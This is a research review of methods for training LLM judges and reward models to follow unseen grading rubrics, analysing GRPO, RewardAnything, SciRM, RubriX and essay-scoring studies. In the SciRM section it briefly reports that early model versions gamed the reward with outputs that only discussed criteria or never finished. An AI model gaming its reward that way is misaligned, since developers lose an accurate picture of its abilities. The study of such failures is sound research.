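An evaluator may apply one standard everywhere because its training never penalized it for doing so. To correct this, developers put a written rubric in every training example, vary the rubric, and reward only the verdict that is correct under it. Suppose a thorough answer and a concise one are compared twice, first under a rubric that favours thoroughness and then under one that favours concision. A model that always picks the thorough answer is right only once, and it must use the rubric to be right both times. Varying the rubric helps only if it changes which answer should win, as it does here. If the training works, a user can supply an unseen rubric without collecting new data.

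### From Prometheus to generative reward models

Prometheus, which Seungone Kim and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early judge model of this kind. Its training data, the Feedback Collection, pairs responses with custom five-level rubrics, all written by GPT-4. According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter model graded as well as GPT-4, so the ability to follow rubrics can be separated from model size. This may overstate how well Prometheus followed rubrics. On similar data, its successor, Prometheus 2, did no better with the criteria than without them, because the better response was usually obvious.

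Later models differ in who supplies the criteria. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 generate the criteria themselves before grading, and *RLBFF* points out that users can't substitute their own. *R3* (2025) instead takes any written rubric as an input, a design it calls "rubric-agnostic". It contrasts this with ArmoRM, a reward model that learns a fixed set of qualities, such as helpfulness, and needs retraining to score a new one. RewardAnything and SciRM, two generative reward models trained with reinforcement learning, also take the rubric as an input.

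### Group-relative policy optimization

Both models learned through *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model receives a rubric and a text to grade, and writes several evaluations, each with its own reasoning and score. SciRM writes four.
2. A program compares each score with the reference score and gives the evaluation a reward.
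3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the evaluation's *advantage*.
4. Training makes the words of an evaluation more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one of four evaluations is correct and earns 1.5, while the other three earn 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct evaluation has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have one of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. Rubrics that the model always or never applies correctly therefore contribute little to training.

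The fourth step limits how far the model can move at once. Let A be the advantage and let ρ be a word's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the evaluation. Training maximizes the average over all words of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a word's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value earns nothing more.

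This procedure doesn't force the model to read the rubric, because GRPO also rewards reasoning that ignores the rubric but happens to reach the right judgment.

### RewardAnything and 50 new principles

To train and test RewardAnything, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, such as favouring clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a test called RABench. For each prompt, ten language models each tried to write a response that followed a given principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm combined their judgments into one reference ranking. Two people checked every test ranking and discarded any that either rejected, which left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses. Nobody checked the roughly 4,000 training rankings.

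RewardAnything ranks all the responses to a prompt in a single reply. Accuracy makes up 85% of its reward, and the rest depends on whether the reply has the right format. Swapping two responses with reference scores of 5 and 2 lowers the reward more than swapping two with scores of 2 and 1, and a score close to the reference earns partial credit.

| Evaluator | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|
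| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Trained without the format reward | 78.5% |
| Trained with credit only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| Tested without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of full rankings | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, its untrained base model | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate reference answers instead of with GRPO | 62.3% |

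RewardAnything beat its base model by 10.6 points on principles it had never seen, and almost matched a much larger model. But the version without principles still scored 67.4%, or 17.4 points above guessing, compared with 31.9 points above guessing for RewardAnything. So general quality could account for more than half of RewardAnything's lead over guessing. One likely reason is that all ten models that wrote the responses were trying to follow the principle, and a stronger model will often do that better, whatever the principle.

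The remaining 14.5 points are good evidence that RewardAnything uses the principles, but not that it judges as people would, because the same four models supplied the answers for both training and testing. Some of the gain over the base model may come from learning those models' scoring tendencies, such as how strict they are. The human check only partly reduces this problem, because annotators approved or rejected a finished ranking instead of making their own.

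Yu and colleagues also tested how the wording of a principle affects RewardAnything's judgments, using the hard section of RM-Bench, which pairs a correct, concise answer with an incorrect, detailed one. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when the principle mentioned only correctness and 81.6% when it put correctness before length. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave the two equal weight. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to ambiguity, but the benchmark always counts the correct answer as better. An evaluator that gave length equal weight, as instructed, should lose points, so part of the drop may come from RewardAnything following the principle.

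Judges trained on varied principles evidently still need principles that set priorities. A principle that only asked for accurate and detailed responses could do worse than "Good responses are preferred". Performance was best when the principle also included a rule for choosing between the two qualities, such as that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one.

### A principle test that hardly needs the principles

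PrincipleBench has human labels, which avoids one weakness of RABench. Its results also confirm that a model can do well without reading the principle.

| Reward model | Receives the principle | Accuracy on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| RLBFF scalar model | Yes | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 89.7% |
| Bradley–Terry model with similar training data | No | 89.5% |
| RLBFF generative model | Yes | 83.8% |
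| RewardAnything | Yes | 73.5% |
| R3 | Yes | 67.2% |

The RLBFF scalar model beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on PrincipleBench by 2.1 points, or about 10 of the 487 pairs. However, it had trained on 1,414 principles drawn from human feedback, and the most common ones concerned clarity, accuracy and relevance. PrincipleBench tests all three, so the model had already seen them in training.

RewardAnything's low score may not reflect a failure to transfer from one set of principles to another, because the comparison was uneven. RewardAnything has 8 billion parameters, while the RLBFF scalar model has 70 billion. On the benchmark, models that compare responses must also choose correctly in both orders, while a scalar model scores each response once. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both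 orders. The both-orders rule can't explain the generative RLBFF model's 83.8%, because that model also scores responses one at a time. *RLBFF* suggests that reasoning models focus too much on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity.

A second experiment offers better support for varied training. It compared a scalar model trained on many principles with one trained only on helpfulness. Given a single principle, accuracy of information, the first model scored 81.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9% for the helpfulness-only model. On JudgeBench the two were almost level, at 70.9% and 71.4% respectively. Learning many standards therefore did little or no harm when the test required only one.

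### How SciRM learns to grade scientific writing

SciRM applies the same idea to scientific writing. Şahinuç and colleagues built it by training Qwen2.5-7B on 58,712 examples. Each prompt contains a query with the text to grade, a criterion with its score levels, and a graded example for every level. Of the eight training criteria, three concern related-work sections and use a 0-or-1 scale. The other five concern review comments, and four of them use a 1-to-5 scale.

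In the first stage of training, the reward depends on the score that the model writes after its reasoning:

| Score in the model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing | −0.5 |
| Not a number | 0 |
| A number that is not on the rubric's scale | 0.25 |
| On the scale but wrong | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1.5 |

During training, SciRM receives a reward of only 0.25 if it gives a score of 4 on a yes-or-no criterion, which encourages it to check which scale applies. But unlike RewardAnything, it gets no extra credit for coming close to the correct score, so if that score is 5, answering 4 earns no more than answering 1.

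Early versions of the model tried to exploit the reward with responses that discussed only the scoring criteria, and some never finished their output. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the output is very short or very long. For long outputs, the penalty is

((L − (1 − k)T) / kT)²,

where L is the length, T is the maximum length and k sets how strict the penalty is. If T is 1,000 words or word pieces and k is 0.1, an output of up to 900 has no penalty for length and one of 950 loses 0.25.

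The second stage, which produces SciRM-Ref, trains the model to correct itself. The researchers take the reasoning from the model's first evaluation, remove the score, and prompt the model to revisit the criteria before giving a final score.

| First score | Final score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |

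In effect, the second stage rewards reaching the correct score from whatever reasoning came first. GRPO compares evaluations only within a group. If every evaluation in a group continues from the same first attempt, a correct final score earns 1.5 more than an incorrect one, whether the first score was right or wrong. Subtracting the group's average then removes the extra reward that the table seems to give for correcting a wrong score over keeping a right one.

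### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Şahinuç and colleagues compared their two models with five open general-purpose models, four models tuned for evaluation and two proprietary models from OpenAI. SciRM's training covered related work and review comments but not revision or novelty.

| Evaluator | Related work | Review comments | Revision | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 70% | 44% | 72% | 41% |
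| Granite 3.3 8B | 73% | 46% | 74% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 47% | 58% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base model | 76% | 49% | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 57% | 81% | 58% |
| Prometheus 7B | 71% | 45% | 73% | 33% |
| Selene 8B | 71% | 50% | 75% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 68% | 45% | 66% | 35% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 78% | 53% | 80% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 79% | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 59% | 80% | 74% |
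| SciRM | 83% | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| SciRM-Ref | 83% | 69% | 78% | 74% |

The clearest gain is on review comments, where SciRM scored 71% and the best other model scored 60%. Part of that lead may come from learning how GPT-4o grades. The review data contain 1,430 comments marked by people and about 10,000 marked by GPT-4o. If the researchers split them at random, GPT-4o supplied the reference marks for about seven in eight test comments. SciRM was trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4o's marks, while the other models had only the rubric and its examples.

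SciRM-Ref has the highest average over the four tasks, at 76%, but it was trained on two of them. On the two new tasks, it also averages 76%, below GPT-5.2 at 77% and o3-mini at 81%.

The revision results are the best evidence that the training transfers to another task, because they come from more than 6,000 judgments. SciRM scored 78%, a modest gain over its base model's 73%. It improved mostly at judging whether a revision was a correct improvement (66% to 73%), and only slightly at judging whether the revision addressed the instruction (80% to 82%). Qwen3-8B scored 81% without this training, so a developer who wanted a small judge for revisions would have done better to choose that newer general-purpose model than to train the older one.

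The novelty results are much weaker evidence. The first stage of training lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The second raised it to 74%, but always answering "agree" would score the same. The trained model's F1 is 0.70, almost equal to the base model's 0.69.

Removing the written reasoning lowered SciRM-Ref's accuracy by 25 points on novelty, 5 on review comments, 2 on related work and 1 on revision. Şahinuç and colleagues take the large drop on novelty as further evidence that the model generalizes to new tasks. The drop suggests that the model needs to reason through an unfamiliar criterion. But the test also removed the reasoning from the graded examples, so the model may have been reacting to a prompt unlike those in its training.

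### One criterion left out, and one that changes

The novelty and revision tasks differ from SciRM's training in several ways at once. In a more controlled test that changed only the criteria, Şahinuç and colleagues removed actionability and grounding from the review data, trained another model on the rest, and tested it on the two removed criteria.

On actionability, a criterion left out of its training, this model scored higher than the best model from any other developer (49%) but lower than the full SciRM-Ref (58%). Its untrained base scored 32%, so it improved by at least 17 points. On grounding, it did worse than Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.2 and o3-mini but better than the other untrained or differently trained models.

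This is better evidence of transfer to a new criterion than the novelty test. Still, the model had trained on similar comments, with a similar 1-to-5 scale and labels from the same graders. One of its remaining criteria was overall helpfulness, which probably correlates with actionability. The model could have improved partly by giving each comment the helpfulness score it had learned to predict.

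One test of whether evaluators notice a change in the rubric uses the opposing rubrics on where a related-work section should state its contribution. On 204 test cases, SciRM scored 86% and its base model 68%. Three other models without SciRM's training scored higher, with Qwen3-8B at 96%, o3-mini at 99.8% and GPT-5.2 at 100%.

GPT-5.2 therefore needed no special training to follow a changing rule, yet it scored only 40% on actionability, compared with SciRM's 62%. Perhaps SciRM mostly learned how the graders used the five levels, which written descriptions often don't specify. If so, SciRM would be more useful to a journal that grades thousands of comments on one fixed scale than to an editor who writes a new rubric every week.

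### Student essays under new rubrics

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test. It uses 500 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, each scored from 0 to 4 under six critical-thinking rubrics, two for each of three skills. One rubric concerns whether a student addresses counterarguments, and another concerns whether the student avoids logical fallacies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rubrics for two skills and tested it on the rubrics for the third, repeating this so that each skill was left out of training once.

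| Model | Exact agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Trained; rubrics and essays both new | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| The same, also trained to label six general traits | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| Trained; rubrics new, essays seen under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, no special training | 49.2% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 53.2% | 0.450 |

When both the rubrics and the essays were new, training raised macro F1 substantially but exact agreement by only 2.7 points. The untrained model had put most essays at a few common levels, which lowers macro F1 more than exact agreement because macro F1 gives rare levels equal weight. Training taught the model to use the whole scale. All six rubrics share that scale, so the model could apply much of what it learned to a new rubric without understanding the new criterion any better.

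The training data for the third trained version included human marks for the test essays, though only under the other rubrics. Kumar and colleagues use this version to isolate the effect of a new rubric, but it may also have learned which essays were good. If an essay received high marks on four criteria, the model can reasonably predict a high mark on a fifth, much like a halo effect. The version trained on neither the essays nor the rubrics is therefore the fairer test of a judge that will grade new work.

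Predicting general traits, such as how clearly an essay links its evidence to its claim, helped that version. But two of the four ways the researchers tried using the traits did worse than using none, so the benefit needs confirmation on other essays. Even with the traits, the trained model was almost 10 points behind GPT-5 in exact agreement.

### New criteria from familiar sources

A model can also seem to transfer well to new rubrics because the test resembles its training in other ways. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) trained RubriX, a judge built from Qwen3-8B, on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. RubriX converts the response and each level description into lists of numbers, then chooses the level whose numbers are most similar to the response's, without writing any text.

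On 6,749 judgments whose criteria and level descriptions were not in its training data, RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the decision model Jev and 49.8% for an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. The paper describes this as generalization to "new criteria of a familiar kind". The careful wording is justified because about 91% of the test judgments come from the Feedback Collection or the company's own synthetic data. Language models wrote both, so RubriX could learn what a deliberately mediocre response from such a model looks like.

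RubriX lost its lead on eight sets of texts that people had marked. Jev had the highest exact accuracy on six of them, and the untrained Qwen judge had the highest on the other two. RubriX was often close. For example, it was within about 5 points of Jev on the health conversations, but it was 14 points behind on a checklist for legal answers.

RubriX's average rank correlation with people was higher than the untrained judge's on five of the six benchmarks, by at most 0.06, and 0.09 lower on the sixth. Some general skill may therefore have transferred, but far less than it appeared to in the first test. RubriX's design may partly explain the limited transfer. It processes the response and the level descriptions separately, so it can't check a particular fact in the response against the rubric.

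### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

Yu and colleagues found that RewardAnything scored 62.3% when trained to imitate reference answers, below the untrained base model's 71.3%. They suggest that the model memorized its examples, while training with GRPO led it to learn something more general.

Other results don't support a general rule. Kumar and colleagues trained their essay model by imitation, and it improved on new rubrics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, also used imitation and raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average from 57.7% to 70.1%. But the judge wrote its own rubrics, and part of the gain may come from better ones. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than judges of similar size that had learned by imitation. Its four benchmarks mostly test general preference and correctness, so the results don't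 show which method is better for unseen rubrics.

A fair comparison would use the same examples for both methods, including written reasoning for the imitation-trained judge to copy, and would test them on rubrics from a different source. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of method.

### Is special training still worthwhile?

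General-purpose models have improved quickly, and a specially trained judge is worth training only if it beats the current ones. *JudgePanel* reports that models specialized for judging do not consistently outperform general ones, and the SciRM comparison suggests the same. The newest general-purpose model from a leading laboratory in these studies of trained judges is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Stronger models are now available, so trained judges' remaining advantage on unseen tasks is probably smaller than the published figures suggest.

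Strictness may be an exception. *ComplexIF* (2026) had three recent judges grade the same responses with the same rubrics. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of the tasks, GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. The 7-point gap between the most lenient and strictest judges is almost four times the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, two of the models they graded. Despite their greater ability, these judges still disagree on what counts as good enough, and examples marked by the rubric's owner could help.

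Those examples can also be used without retraining the model. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged, settles one interpretation of the rubric in advance, requires evidence from the text for each score, and then adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale. Removing any of the three steps made the results worse. This method is easier to repeat for a new rubric than retraining, although the last step still needs some human scores.

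Speed is another reason to train a small judge. RubriX's training took 2.8 hours on one processor, and SciRM's took about three days. A trained scalar model such as RLBFF's takes less than a tenth of a second per task, while the generative models take more than ten seconds. The time saved matters more to a developer who needs millions of scores than to an editor comparing a few drafts.

### New criteria, new scales and new tasks

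Claims that a judge "generalizes to unseen rubrics" can refer to very different tests. The table compares the share of correct judgments made by trained models and their base models.

| Test | What was new | What was familiar | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubriX, held-out rubrics | Criteria and level descriptions | Sources of the data | 49.8% | 75.4% |
| SciRM without actionability | Criterion | Type of text, scale and graders | 32% | 49–58% |
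| RewardAnything | Principles and prompts | Models that supplied the answers | 71.3% | 81.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues' essays | Rubrics and essays | Type of essay and scale | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| SciRM on revision | Task and criteria | Two-level scale | 73% | 78% |
| SciRM-Ref on novelty | Task and criterion | Two-level scale | 71% | 74% |

The evidence that trained judges can transfer to a *new criterion* is fairly good, particularly when the texts and graders resemble those in training. The three largest gains all came from tests of this kind, where language models supplied many or all of the correct answers. When people supplied the marks and the essays were new, the gain in exact agreement was small.

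A new task is harder for the judge than a new criterion alone, because the kind of text changes too. SciRM's improvement on revision shows that some skill can carry over, but one modest gain is weak evidence for using a single trained judge on any kind of writing.

Transfer to a *new scale* is almost untested. RewardAnything used scores from 1 to 5 for training and testing, as did Kumar and colleagues. SciRM used two-level and five-level scales in training, but only the two-level scale for its new tasks. A model could pass all these tests and still fail when a rubric makes 1 the best score or defines a 3 differently.

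Researchers could partly test whether a judge can follow an unfamiliar rubric by converting existing marks to a new scale. For example, a text marked 4 on a 1-to-5 scale should get a 2 if the scale is reversed so that 1 is the best score. If the new rubric instead merges levels 1 and 2 into "poor" and levels 4 and 5 into "good", the text should be marked "good". A judge that applies the scale as defined should make both conversions, while one that has only learned to recognize texts that were marked 4 will keep giving 4s.
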